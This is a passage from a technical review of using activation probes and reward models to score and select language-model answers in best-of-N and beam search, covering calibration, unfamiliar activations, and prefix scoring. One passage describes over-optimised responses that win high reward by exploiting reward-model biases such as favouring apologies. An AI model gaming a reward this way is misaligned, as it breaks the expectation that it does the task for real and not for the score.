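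Several of their other results show errors that all the answers to a question share. On TriviaQA training questions, they compared the probe's average score over ten answers with the model's true accuracy on that question. For Qwen, the typical (root-mean-square) difference was 0.187, compared with 0.229 for a single answer's score, so averaging left about two-thirds of the squared difference.

The clearest case comes from MMLU, a broad exam-style multiple-choice benchmark. Xi's team retrained the probe on MMLU questions and presented each test question with its options in four different orders. The probe's overall ECE was 0.030, but its average score was 0.67 on questions where Qwen gave the same wrong answer in every order. Selecting questions because the answers were wrong guarantees some overestimate, but 0.67 is far above zero, and resampling would not expose the mistake.

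The TriviaQA probe's calibration did not carry over to MATH-500. Its ECE there was 0.40, although its pooled AUROC was still 0.86. Of Qwen's MATH-500 answers that could be scored, 94% were correct, compared with 73% on TriviaQA.

In the end, the team used the probe to estimate confidence instead of to select answers. They trained models to state the probe's scores in words, then replaced each answer's score with the average over 20 answers to the same question. On benchmarks outside the training data, averaging lowered the trained model's ECE from 0.113 to 0.099 for Qwen and from 0.140 to 0.089 for Ministral, with almost no effect on AUROC. This suggests that the score differences between answers to the same question were mostly noise for this purpose.

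All the ECE figures are for ordinary answers. Xi's team reported accuracy but not average scores for the answers the probe selected, so there is no measurement to compare with the toy example's drop from 82% to 54%.

### Probes that did help with selection

Results on factual questions can also be better. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) had three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters answer about 1,700 questions on four kinds of fact, such as who wrote a book or which company makes a product. They sampled 1,000 answers per question and added the greedy answer, which the model produces by always choosing the most probable next token. Their linear probe used an activation computed from the question and the complete answer.

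| Method | Average accuracy over the three models |
|---|---|
| One random sample | 13.3% |
| Greedy answer | 21.2% |
| Majority vote | 22.0% |
| Most probable sampled answer | 22.3% |
| Probe's choice | 23.7% |
| Oracle | 44.3% |

The probe improved on the greedy answer by 2.5 percentage points (12% in relative terms) and on the majority vote by 1.7 points. The gains over greedy were statistically significant for all three models, though the gain for Gemma-2-9B was only one point. On about a fifth of all questions, the probe ranked a wrong answer first even though the 1,000 samples included a right one. So the probe carried information about individual answers, but using it to choose among 1,000 samples gave a fairly small improvement.

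Some of the missing accuracy arose because the model had never sampled the true answer, so the probe could not choose it. When Gekhman and colleagues added the true answer by hand to those questions, the accuracy of the probe's choice rose to 32.0%. The probe could therefore recognise some answers that the model practically never wrote.

One example from Gekhman's team shows good ranking with poor calibration, the reverse of what Xi's team found. The question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles a BMW engine's. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The probe ranked both correct answers, "Volvo Buses" and "Volvo", above all four wrong ones. But "Volvo", the only correct answer the model had sampled, scored 0.08. A search would have correctly returned "Volvo", but with a score low enough to imply that it was almost certainly wrong. Gekhman's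 team measured ranking and final accuracy, not the calibration of the selected answers.

The gains were larger in mathematics. SWIFT, a small probe that Guo and colleagues built for best-of-N, uses activations from every layer at every token. One linear function gives each token a score and another gives it a weight. The solution's score is the weighted average of its token scores. The table shows SWIFT's accuracy on MATH.

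| Model | One sample | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0% | 49.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0% | 57.8% | 61.6% | 62.8% |

The test set had 500 problems, so each figure has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a 95% interval extends more than four points either way. The smallest model's drop from 54.6% to 53.6% is a difference of five problems, too few to show whether adding candidates had begun to lower accuracy. The gains of 12 to 15 points from one sample to 64 are too large to be chance. They show that the probe ranks solutions to the same problem better than random, since a probe that detected only difficulty would have gained nothing. They don't show whether it beats a majority vote, because the main comparison was with text-based reward models. Guo's team reported the accuracy of the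 selected solutions, but not how well the probe's scores for them matched that accuracy.

Prasad and colleagues, whose success rate kept rising up to 256 samples, used probes for a narrower choice. When a monitoring probe flags a claim as a likely hallucination, the model writes several attempts to retract or correct it, and a second probe scores the attempts. Retractions and corrections have separate scoring probes because what makes a good retraction differs from what makes a good correction. All the candidates concern the same claim, so a higher success rate from selection means the probe can rank them.

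Selection contributed less to their headline result, a 58% reduction in hallucinations with best-of-32, than it might seem. Ten points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, and 35 came from inserting the corrections into the text, which affected what the model wrote afterwards. The remaining 13 came from attempts that fixed the flagged claim. Dropping best-of-32 reduced the effect only slightly.

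Prasad's team trained the probes on activations from the original model but, in the best-of-32 runs, applied them to the model after reinforcement learning. They argue that this works because reinforcement learning started from the original model's weights. They reported success rates for the selected attempts, but not whether the probes' scores were still accurate on them.

A probe with a very high pooled AUROC can still improve selection only modestly. In *Getting the Parameters Right*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would fill in a parameter correctly when calling an external tool. The AUROC was 0.986 on data like the training data. Choosing among several candidate calls by probe score added 4.6 points of final accuracy on the two benchmarks with the most deeply nested parameters, a gain that doesn't measure calibration after selection. Each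 probe used the activation just before the model wrote a value. For the first parameter of a call, that activation is the same for every candidate, so the probe can predict how likely an error is but gives every candidate value the same score. Yu and colleagues also found that a probe became less accurate on other datasets, models or sampling temperatures, and they trained a new one for each domain.

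### Training on pairs of answers to one question

If the trouble is that difficulty dominates the training signal, the direct response is to remove difficulty from it. Take a right and a wrong answer to the same question, with activations h⁺ and h⁻, and let s = w·h + b be the probe's score before the sigmoid. A pairwise loss penalises the probe when the right answer doesn't score well above the wrong one:

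loss = −log sigmoid(s⁺ − s⁻), where s⁺ − s⁻ = w·(h⁺ − h⁻)

In the pairwise loss, the constant b cancels, and so does any part of the activation that the two answers share. Suppose the right and wrong answers to a hard question score −1.5 and −2.0, and those to an easy question score 2.5 and 2.0. Both pairs differ by 0.5, so their losses are equal. The wrong answer to the easy question outscores the right answer to the hard one by 3.5. This would lower the probe's pooled AUROC but does not affect the pairwise loss or a search, which chooses only among answers to the same question.

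Gekhman's team got much of the same effect by choosing the training data, and kept the ordinary logistic regression. They were concerned that right answers in ordinary samples come mostly from questions the model can answer and wrong ones from questions it can't, so the probe might learn to recognise the kind of question. They therefore used 2,000 questions that the model answered correctly with greedy decoding, took the greedy answer as the right example, and sampled at a high temperature to get a wrong answer to the same question. Because every question contributed one right and one wrong answer, its difficulty could not predict the label. They did not test whether this worked better than training on ordinary samples.

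Such pairs can introduce a different shortcut. The right answer was always the model's most natural one and the wrong answer came from high-temperature sampling, so a probe could learn to recognise answers the model is likely to produce. The probe seems to have learned more than that, since its choices were 1.4 points more accurate than the most probable sampled answer. A probe trained on pairs can also still learn surface features such as length, which can differ between two answers to the same question.

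Pairwise training sacrifices calibration. Adding 5 to the scores of all answers to one question leaves the pairwise loss unchanged, so the absolute level of a score is meaningless until a separate step sets it. Logistic regression on balanced pairs does give the level a meaning, but only for an artificial population in which half the answers are right, whereas about 13% of random samples were right in Gekhman's test.

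Guo's team found that training with a pairwise loss did not improve selection. They retrained SWIFT on MATH with the loss above and compared it with ordinary cross-entropy, which treats each solution separately. Averaged over the three models and three values of N, accuracy was 57.0% with the pairwise loss and 57.5% with cross-entropy. Nearly all of the difference came from one of the nine settings, Llama-3.1-8B at N = 64, where the pairwise version was 4.4 points lower. Another loss, which compares a whole set of candidate solutions at once, averaged 55.1%.

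This is weaker evidence against pairs than it looks, because the training set had eight solutions for each of 6,000 problems, so even the ordinary version was trained on many right and wrong solutions to the same problem. The probe in Xi's experiment was trained on about one answer per question, so pairs might help more there. A fairer test would fit two probes to the same number of labelled answers, one with a single answer per question and one with pairs, and compare their within-question AUROC.

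## Activations unlike those the probe was trained on

A probe gives any activation a score, even one unlike those it was trained on. So a probe that ranks ordinary answers to the same question well may still score an unusual answer wrongly. How often this affects a search depends on how the probe behaves on unfamiliar activations and how often the search reaches them.

### Directions that the training data barely cover

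An activation with 2,048 entries is a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. The activations of ordinary answers vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in many others, so they occupy a wide but very thin region, which researchers often call a manifold. An activation outside that region is off-manifold.

Training data determine a probe's weights only in directions where the training activations vary. Suppose the training activations in one direction average 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the probe has a weight of 2 there. For a typical training answer, this direction moves the logit (the sum w·h + b before the sigmoid) by about 0.2, enough to change a score from 0.50 to 0.55. An error in the weight would therefore barely affect the training scores. But a candidate with a value of 1.5 in this direction moves the logit by 3, which changes its score from 0.50 to 0.95.

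The weight of 2 may also be mostly noise. For plain logistic regression with scores near 0.5, the standard error of the weight on a direction that is uncorrelated with the others is about

2 / (s√n)

where s is the standard deviation of the training activations in that direction and n is the number of training examples. With 400 examples and s = 0.1, the standard error is 1, so a fitted weight of 2 is compatible with a true weight anywhere from about 0 to 4. In a direction with s = 1, the standard error would be only 0.1. And even if 2 is right for the training data, the relationship may not continue out to fifteen standard deviations.

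Many probes have fewer training examples than weights. For example, activations in Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 entries, but 1,800 training examples can vary in at most 1,799 directions, so at least 2,297 directions have no variation. These directions are often harmless, because a training method that starts from zero weights or penalises large ones keeps the weights along them at or near zero. Directions with a little variation are more dangerous, because a chance correlation with correctness can produce a large weight.

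### Measuring unfamiliarity with Mahalanobis distance

The usual measure of how unfamiliar an activation h is compares it with the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training activations:

D(h) = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) )

This is the Mahalanobis distance. If the directions are uncorrelated, D² is the sum of the squared deviations, each measured in standard deviations of its own direction. On its own, a deviation of 1.5 gives a distance of 15 in the thin direction above, but only 1.5 in a direction with a standard deviation of 1. Straight-line distance would be 1.5 in both cases. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) gives this sensitivity to low-variance directions as a reason for using the Mahalanobis distance.

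Under the conditions of the standard-error formula, and ignoring the error in b, the standard error of the probe's logit is about 2D/√n. Doubling an activation's distance D from the training mean therefore doubles the logit's standard error.

Miao and colleagues flag a response as an outlier if a distance as large as its own would occur less than 1% of the time. They calculate this from the chi-squared distribution, which D² follows if the activations are normally distributed. Because D counts all directions equally, it can miss an unusual value in one of the few directions that the probe relies on. In 2,048 dimensions, D² averages 2,048 with a standard deviation of 64. A deviation of 15 standard deviations in one direction adds about 225 to D², which stands out clearly. A deviation of 5 adds only about 25, which is well within the normal variation. But if the probe's weight on that direction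 is 2, the smaller deviation still moves the score in the example above from 0.50 to 0.62 if the direction's standard deviation is 0.05, and to 0.73 if it is 0.1.

A large distance does not mean that an answer is wrong, either. In *ALIEN*, Zabolotnyi, Makarov and colleagues (2025) tested ways to detect errors made by language models fine-tuned to classify text. For one model's judgments of film reviews, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.79 for a linear probe on the last layer. On a task with 27 emotions, distance did no better than chance, while the probe reached 0.65. Distance is more useful for flagging probe scores that may be unreliable than for replacing them.

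### How far a search can move the distribution

Best-of-N can only return an answer the model wrote. If a region of activations has probability p among the model's ordinary answers to a question, the search can select from it only if at least one of the N candidates falls there. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is never more than Np. With p = 0.1%, the bound is 6.4% at N = 64, and the exact chance is 40% at N = 512.

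Selected candidates can therefore be rare, but they are still answers the model itself produces. The bound requires independent samples from an unchanged model, which is how Guo and colleagues set up best-of-N for their probe. The bound also limits the average error in the scores of selected answers. If a probe's scores differ from the true chance of correctness by 0.01 on average over the model's answers to a question, they differ by at most 0.64 on average over answers that are each selected from 64 samples.

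That limit is loose, and a realistic search would usually stay well below it. For example, suppose the logits of ordinary candidates have a standard deviation of 1, and 1% of candidates are unfamiliar, with an additional independent error in their logits whose standard deviation is 3. The search then selects an unfamiliar candidate about 14% of the time at N = 64 and 58% at N = 512, because the scores of unfamiliar candidates are more spread out. Wrong answers fill the top of the range for the same reason when they have the larger errors.

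Beam search has a much weaker limit on how much it can raise a path's probability. Suppose a search with one beam samples 8 possible next steps, keeps the one with the highest score, and does this ten times. Each choice can multiply the probability of a given step by up to 8, so the whole search can multiply the probability of a path by up to 8^10, or about a billion, and a bound that large offers no protection. The program scores only 80 prefixes, but each step starts from a prefix that earlier choices may already have made unusual.

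Suppose that at every step 20% of the model's continuations have some odd feature that the probe overrates. Ordinary sampling produces an answer with the feature in all ten steps about once in 10 million attempts. A beam search that samples 8 continuations per step has an 83% chance of finding at least one with the feature at each step, so it returns an answer with the feature in all ten steps 16% of the time. Real steps are not independent, and the probe may not reward the same oddity each time. Still, a beam search that scores 80 prefixes can produce answers that best-of-80 would almost never produce.

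Both bounds limit only how far selected answers can differ from the model's ordinary answers to the same question, not how far that question can differ from those in the probe's training data. Most of the evidence on probes and unfamiliar activations concerns the difference between questions.

### Probes tested on other datasets

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes on up to 1,800 examples each in their main experiments and tested them on data increasingly different from the training set. The study did not use search to select the answers. The tests used three datasets with short answers, such as TriviaQA, and three with long answers, two of which were news summaries.

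The prediction-rejection ratio measures how the average quality of the remaining answers improves as answers are discarded, starting with those the probe is most uncertain about. It is 1 for the best possible order, 0 for a random order and negative for an order worse than random. The table gives this ratio for Llama-3.1-8B. The probes are small neural networks that use activations averaged over the answer's tokens. Answer quality comes from an automatic comparison with a reference answer, except in the last column, where a language model judged it.

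| Training data | Short answers, middle layer | Short answers, last layer | Long answers, middle layer | Long answers, middle layer, model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Many other datasets, including the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| One other dataset, same task | 0.26 | −0.12 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Several datasets, different task | 0.35 | −0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
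| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.08 |

On short answers, the model's own probability for its answer, which needs no training, scored 0.57. The middle-layer probe beat it only when the training and test data came from the same dataset. On long answers, the probe lost most of its usefulness whenever the test dataset differed from the training dataset, though less so when a language model judged the answers. Differences of about 0.05 between rows mean little because most results come from a single training run.

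The activations still contained information about correctness, since linear probes worked reasonably well when Stacey and colleagues fitted a separate one to each dataset. But when they projected TriviaQA activations onto directions that predicted quality on a different task, good and bad answers largely overlapped. They conclude that the relationship between activations and correctness appears to change from one dataset to another, especially for long answers. This problem differs from a badly determined weight because a probe's direction can be wrong for the new data even when it is exactly right for the training data.

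One of their comparisons does fit the account of thin directions. It used linear probes on middle-layer activations, with results averaged across two models (Llama and Gemma-2-9B) and three datasets.

| How the linear probe was fitted | Same dataset | Different task |
|---|---|---|
| Least squares, no restraint on the weights | 0.39 | 0.05 |
| Least squares with a penalty on large weights | 0.44 | 0.11 |
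| Least squares on the main directions of variation only | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Gradient descent | 0.52 | 0.26 |

The lower three methods all limit the weights on directions with little variation. Gradient descent does so because it changes those weights most slowly. All three also improved results on the same dataset, so they probably reduced overfitting in general, and the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of directions with little variation.

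The choice of token also mattered, but testing on the training dataset alone would not have shown this. When trained and tested on the same dataset, a probe on the last answer token scored 0.57 and a probe on the average over all answer tokens scored 0.58. When trained on a different task, they scored 0.09 and 0.25. Many probes used for search read a single token near the end.

Mahalanobis distance detected the change of dataset. Stacey and colleagues built a combined score that relies more on the model's own answer probability as the distance grows, and ignores the probe once the distance exceeds the median for the training examples. On short answers, the combined score matched the answer probability to two decimals in the three most distant settings for both models, which suggests that nearly all the test activations were beyond that median.

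These results show how badly a probe can do on unfamiliar activations, but the shifts are larger than anything best-of-N can cause on familiar questions. Each shift also combines several changes, because a new dataset usually differs in subject, difficulty and answer length. The prediction-rejection ratio pools questions, so part of the decline may come from probe scores that no longer track which questions are hard.

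### Very long inputs

Length alone can make a probe fail. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, rather than to judge whether the model's answers were correct. The training prompts were short. The long test prompts surrounded a request with computer code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

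| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest value of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe (learned weighting of tokens) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe, trained in the same way, and differ only in how they combine tokens at test time. So the weights could still detect a harmful passage in a long prompt, but averaging diluted its signal, since a 200-token request makes up about 0.02% of a 900,000-token prompt. An averaged activation can therefore be unlike the training data even when the activations of individual tokens resemble it.

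Taking the highest token score fixed the missed attacks but caused many false alarms. This method selects one score from hundreds of thousands, so it has the same problem as best-of-N with a very large N.

In Kramár and colleagues' experiments, training the attention probe on long prompts solved most of the problem but cost 22 times as much as training it on short ones. Another probe, which takes the highest weighted average over windows of ten tokens, was trained only on short prompts and missed 3.0% of long attacks, with 1.2% false alarms. Candidates for the same question differ far less in length than these prompts, so this effect should be much smaller in a search.

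### Are high-scoring answers unusual inside the model?

If optimising a score leads to unfamiliar activations, overrated answers should produce different activations from normal ones. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, found such a difference in reinforcement learning with a text-based reward model. They sorted responses to 100 prompts by hand into normal and over-optimised ones, with eight of each per prompt. Over-optimised responses get high scores by exploiting the reward model's biases, such as a tendency to score responses with apologies higher.

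Huang and colleagues then averaged each response's last-layer activations over its tokens and compared the averages by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The similarity averaged 0.75 among normal responses and 0.67 among over-optimised ones, but only 0.45 between the two groups.

These differences arose in training, not in search. Reinforcement learning can make a model often write a response that the original model would almost never write, so no bound like Np applies. People also sorted the responses by hand, presumably recognising the over-optimised ones by visible patterns in the text, and texts that share a pattern would have similar activations anyway. A difference between two groups also doesn't show that either is far from a probe's training data.

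Other studies of training give mixed results. Miao and colleagues found that, across four language models, responses GPT-4 identified as exploiting the reward model had much larger Mahalanobis distances than normal responses. But they measured the distances in a compressed layer they had built into their own reward model, and did not observe the pattern in standard reward models.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports nearly the opposite. When training held a model more strongly to its starting point, its responses were closer to the centre of the reward model's training data, yet a group of reward models showed more uncertainty about them. The paper measured closeness by cosine distance, which ignores how much the training data vary in each direction. Responses could therefore be close to the centre by this measure and still be unusual in a direction where the training data vary little.

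A brief look through the literature found no direct measurement of how unusual the selected candidates' activations are in search with probes. A simple way to measure this would be to rank all N candidates for each question by Mahalanobis distance from the probe's training activations and record the position of the candidate with the highest probe score. If selection were unrelated to distance, the average position would be in the middle. A drift toward the far end as N grows would show that the two are related. This needs no correctness labels, only activations that the probe already uses.

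The nearest evidence comes from a text-based reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used the reward model to select the highest-scoring of N solutions that Llama-3.2-3B wrote to each GSM8K problem, with N up to 512. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. They argue that a larger N selects more atypical solutions, whose high scores come from the reward model's errors. Subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar activations inside the reward model raised accuracy at N = 512 to 81.1%. This supports their explanation only indirectly, because the penalty also favoured solutions in the required format, which alone could have raised accuracy.

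Very rare answers could cause a decline this large. If one answer in 5,000 were of a kind that is always wrong and always gets the highest score, such answers would be selected about 10% of the time at N = 512, lowering accuracy from 79% to about 72%. A training set of 1,800 ordinary answers would probably contain none of them.

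## Scores on unfinished answers

Most scores in a beam search are for prefixes, and these scores are harder to interpret than scores on complete answers. A complete answer is right or wrong, but a prefix can be free of errors and still lead to a wrong answer, or contain an error that the model later corrects.

### Three things a prefix score can mean

Suppose the question is how many positive integers below 100 are divisible by 3 or 5. A model has written two steps, that there are 33 multiples of 3 and that there are 19 multiples of 5. Both are right. It still has to add the two numbers and subtract the six multiples of 15, which the sum counts twice, to get 46. If the model forgets the subtraction in 30% of its attempts and makes no other mistakes, an ideal score for this prefix depends on the question it answers:

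- Is the last step correct? The score should be 1.
- Is everything so far correct? The score should also be 1.
- Will the final answer be correct? The score should be 0.7.

If the next step gives the total as 52, both that step and the prefix as a whole are wrong. But the chance of a right final answer may still be above zero, because a model that rechecks its work may correct the double counting.

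Each step score estimates the chance that a step is right if the earlier ones were, so researchers usually multiply the scores to get the probability that everything so far is correct. They estimate the chance of eventual success with rollouts, in which the model completes the same prefix many times and they take the share of right answers. This chance depends on the model. A strong model may finish the counting problem correctly nearly every time from a prefix where a weak one usually fails.

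*Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares beam searches that used different kinds of score. The main experiments used text-based reward models with 7 billion parameters to guide Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. One search ranked prefixes by the product of their step scores. Another ranked them by the final outcome predicted by a rollout-trained version of the same reward model. Both searches kept five prefixes and tried five next steps for each.

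| Benchmark | One sample | Beam search, product of step scores | Beam search, predicted outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 70.6% | 77.4% | 80.1% |
| OlympiadBench (mathematics) | 33.6% | 38.5% | 43.8% |
| ScienceQA | 56.0% | 44.8% | 64.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 35.1% | 31.1% | 49.9% |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 44.2% | 38.0% | 55.0% |
| Average | 47.9% | 46.0% | 58.7% |

Outside mathematics, searching on step scores gave worse results than not searching. Fadeeva and colleagues point out that a step can be correct without making progress, for example by restating the problem. A search that rewards only correctness will favour such steps. The token counts fit this explanation, since the search on step scores generated about 19,800 tokens per question, compared with about 12,300 for the search on predicted outcomes.

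The comparison is partly confounded because the outcome predictor had extra training on rollouts and the step scorer did not. Much of the lost accuracy also came from how the final answer was chosen. Choosing by majority vote among the five finished answers, instead of by the highest product of step scores, raised average accuracy from 46.0% to 57.0%. So the search on step scores often produced right answers that the product rule did not select.

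### Errors that have not happened yet

A step score usually overestimates the chance that the finished solution will be correct. In a ten-step solution where each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error and the model never corrects one, a perfect error detector gives 1.00 to every error-free prefix, even though any remaining steps could still introduce errors.

| Correct steps so far | Error detector's score | Chance of a right final answer |
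|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.00 | 77% |
| 9 | 1.00 | 95% |
| 10 | 1.00 | 100% |

A probe trained only on finished answers can fail in the same way. The wrong answers in its training data already contain their errors, so it can learn to recognise signs of an error. An early prefix has few such signs because the model hasn't made most of its mistakes yet. A probe that relies on these signs therefore gives the prefix a high score, though its scores may be meaningless on activations from the middle of an answer.

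Activations can contain information about how likely a model is to make an error it has not yet made. Zhang and colleagues trained a probe on R1-Distill-Llama-8B to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be right, using activations from paragraphs before that answer. Accuracy reached 79% at the answer itself. It was 14 points lower a tenth of the way through the text leading up to the answer, 10 points lower halfway through, and 5 points lower just before the end. Calibration was worst at the first paragraph, but the ECE fell to its minimum of 0.03 about 60% of the way through, well before accuracy peaked. A probe's scores can therefore be well calibrated even when the probe cannot predict the outcome well.

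The remedy is to train on prefixes labelled with the final outcome. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, prove what such a probe estimates if it fits its training distribution perfectly:

ideal score = E[ chance of success from the prefix | activations so far ]

The ideal score is the average chance of a right answer over all prefixes that look the same to the probe. If half of them lead to a right answer 90% of the time and the other half only 30% of the time, the ideal score for all of them is 0.6. The average also counts each solution once per step, so a wrong solution with 40 steps has four times the weight of a right one with ten. The labels come from ordinary sampling, so they don't describe the prefixes that a search selects or the chance of success when a search writes the rest of the answer.

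### Measuring and correcting the overestimate

In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) measured how much text-based process reward models overestimate unfinished answers. They sampled solutions from six language models, cut them into prefixes, and completed each prefix several times to estimate its chance of success. They compared these estimates with the scores of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, a strong process reward model.

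The expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.10 and 0.28 on MATH-500 and between 0.24 and 0.51 on 60 AIME problems, and most of the error was overestimation. On MATH-500, calibration was worst for the weakest model, Llama-3.2-1B. On AIME, it was worst for two reasoning models, so a weak generator is not the only cause. Park and colleagues note that a reward model's input does not include which model is generating the answer, although the chance of success depends on it. A probe has an advantage because it works on the activations of one known model.

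Their correction replaces the reward model's output layer with one that predicts several quantiles of the chance of success, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. If the 10% quantile is 0.3, the true chance should be below 0.3 for only about one in ten such prefixes. To train a prediction r of the quantile at level β against a measured success rate p, they minimise

loss = β · max(0, p − r) + (1 − β) · max(0, r − p)

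At β = 0.1, the loss penalizes an overestimate nine times as much as an underestimate of the same size, which makes the prediction lower and more conservative. The training data came from 500 MATH questions.

After the correction, the ECE of the median prediction was between 0.09 and 0.15 on MATH-500 and below 0.10 for all six models on AIME. The AIME result is less impressive than it looks, partly because Llama-3.2-1B solves only 0.4% of these problems, so a score near zero for every prefix would already have a tiny ECE. Park and colleagues also report a version of ECE that gives every score bin equal weight. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, the correction reduced ordinary ECE from 0.28 to 0.08 but the equal-weight version only from 0.46 to 0.40, because some sparsely filled bins were still far off. If those were the high-scoring bins, a search would pick candidates from them.

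Park and colleagues use the quantiles to decide how many samples to draw, not which one to return. If each sample is right with probability p, the number needed to get at least one right answer with probability C is

n = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

For C = 0.99, this gives two samples at p = 0.9 and 44 at p = 0.1. If the scorer gives 0.9 when the true value is 0.1, the program stops after two samples, with only a 19% chance that either is right. Similarly, in the experiment, the program with uncorrected scores drew about one sample per MATH-500 question from Llama-3.1-8B and got 46.7% right, the same as with no search. With corrected scores, it used 36% of a 64-sample budget and got 62.2% right, compared with 64.4% for the full budget. The original reward model chose the answer in every case.

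In beam search, using less computation sometimes produced better answers. With R1-Qwen-7B on 60 AIME problems, a fixed search that scored 64 extended prefixes per step solved 13.3% (eight problems), slightly fewer than a single sample (14.1%). A version that used the corrected scores to try fewer next steps solved 31.7% (19 problems) with less than half the computation. Trying fewer candidates per step also weakens selection on the reward model's errors, which may explain part of the gain, but the experiment did not isolate this effect.

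Quantile regression fits each quantile separately, so the predicted 60% quantile can end up below the 50% quantile, which is impossible for a real distribution. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) avoids this with optimal transport, which turns one probability distribution into another with the least total movement. For distributions over a single number, the optimal map never reverses the order of two values, so the quantiles cannot cross. The paper's network learns such a map from the reward model's score to the measured success rates, using the reward model's activations as input. A user can then compute any quantile, not only those fixed in training.

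With the same Qwen reward model, optimal transport reduced ECE by an average of 70% on MATH-500 and 52% on AIME. Quantile regression reduced it by 47% and 25%, but Ma and colleagues used their own version of that method, and the MATH-500 evaluation included questions from the training set. The results also aren't comparable with Park's, since the uncorrected ECE for R1-Qwen-7B on AIME was 0.77 in Ma's paper and 0.51 in Park's. Optimal transport reduced the 0.77 to 0.42, which is still a very large error. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on how well the reward model ranks answers and is sensitive to changes in the problems.

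Both corrections use prefixes from ordinary samples. Neither paper reports whether the corrected scores stay accurate for prefixes that have survived several rounds of beam search.

### How search compounds the errors

Beam search selects candidates at every step, whereas best-of-N selects only once. When the score is a product of step scores, the overestimates multiply. Suppose the steps that a search keeps are each correct with probability 0.90, but selection has raised their average score to 0.95. After ten steps, the product of the scores is about 0.60, while the probability that all ten steps are correct is 0.90^10, or about 0.35.

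A score computed afresh for each prefix does not multiply in this way, but its errors can persist. If a probe overrates a prefix because of something in its text, that text remains after the next step. With five prefixes and five continuations each, the continuations of a single overrated prefix can fill the beam in one round, leaving the search no alternatives if that prefix was wrong. Repeated selection can also produce prefixes that ordinary sampling almost never would, which the loose bound for beam search allows.

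The search doesn't return to prefixes it has discarded. If it has a 95% chance at each step of keeping at least one prefix that can still succeed, it has a 60% chance of still having one after ten steps. In the other 40% of cases, more computation at later steps cannot lead to a successful answer.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, studied these losses using verifiers fine-tuned from 7-billion-parameter language models rather than probes. Some verifiers predicted whether a prefix would lead to a right answer, and others predicted whether its steps were correct. They compared search guided by these verifiers with repeated sampling, which generates complete solutions independently. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one returned solution is right.

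Search did better when only one solution was returned. On GSM8K, step-correctness verifiers raised coverage by more than 20 points in that case, but the advantage was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 the search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, searches with outcome-predicting verifiers fell behind at four solutions and were about 20 points behind at 32, so a score can mislead a search even when it predicts the right quantity.

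Results were worst on the hardest problems. For DeepSeekMath-7B on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels, search with the outcome verifier gained 7 points with one solution but lost 24 points with 32 solutions. When the training data left out that level, search gained 1 point with one solution and lost 33 points with 32 solutions.

Repeated sampling has an advantage on coverage because independent solutions vary more than solutions that share prefixes. A user who needs one answer must still choose among the 32, and Yu and colleagues did not measure how well a verifier would do that. The result shows that the search loses right answers, but it does not show whether repeated sampling plus a verifier would return more of them.

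To find where the losses occurred, they completed every prefix in searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates per step. They called a prefix valid if at least one of 4 completions on GSM8K, or one of 16 on MATH, was right. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with outcome verifiers, the verifier discarded all the available valid prefixes at some step. In the rest, the model failed to write any valid prefix at some step. A prefix could count as valid with only one right completion in 16, so many of the discarded prefixes may have been unlikely to lead to a right answer anyway.

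Yu and colleagues then replaced strict selection with random sampling that favored higher-scoring prefixes. This made the search more likely to keep a valid prefix. In the most random setting, a prefix scored 1 would have only about 11% better odds than one scored 0, but on MATH the search still kept a valid prefix 6 points more often than it did by taking the top eight. Eight random prefixes are more varied than the eight highest-scoring ones, so at least one is more likely to be valid. This does not mean that random selection would give more accurate final answers.

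Fadeeva and colleagues did measure final accuracy for a related method. It accepts each proposed step with a probability that depends on the step's score and predicted outcome, generates five solutions this way, and takes a majority vote. With the best of four settings, it averaged 63.1% accuracy. The best beam search, which used the same two scores and also ended in a vote, averaged 60.8%.

### ReProbe, a probe built for beam search

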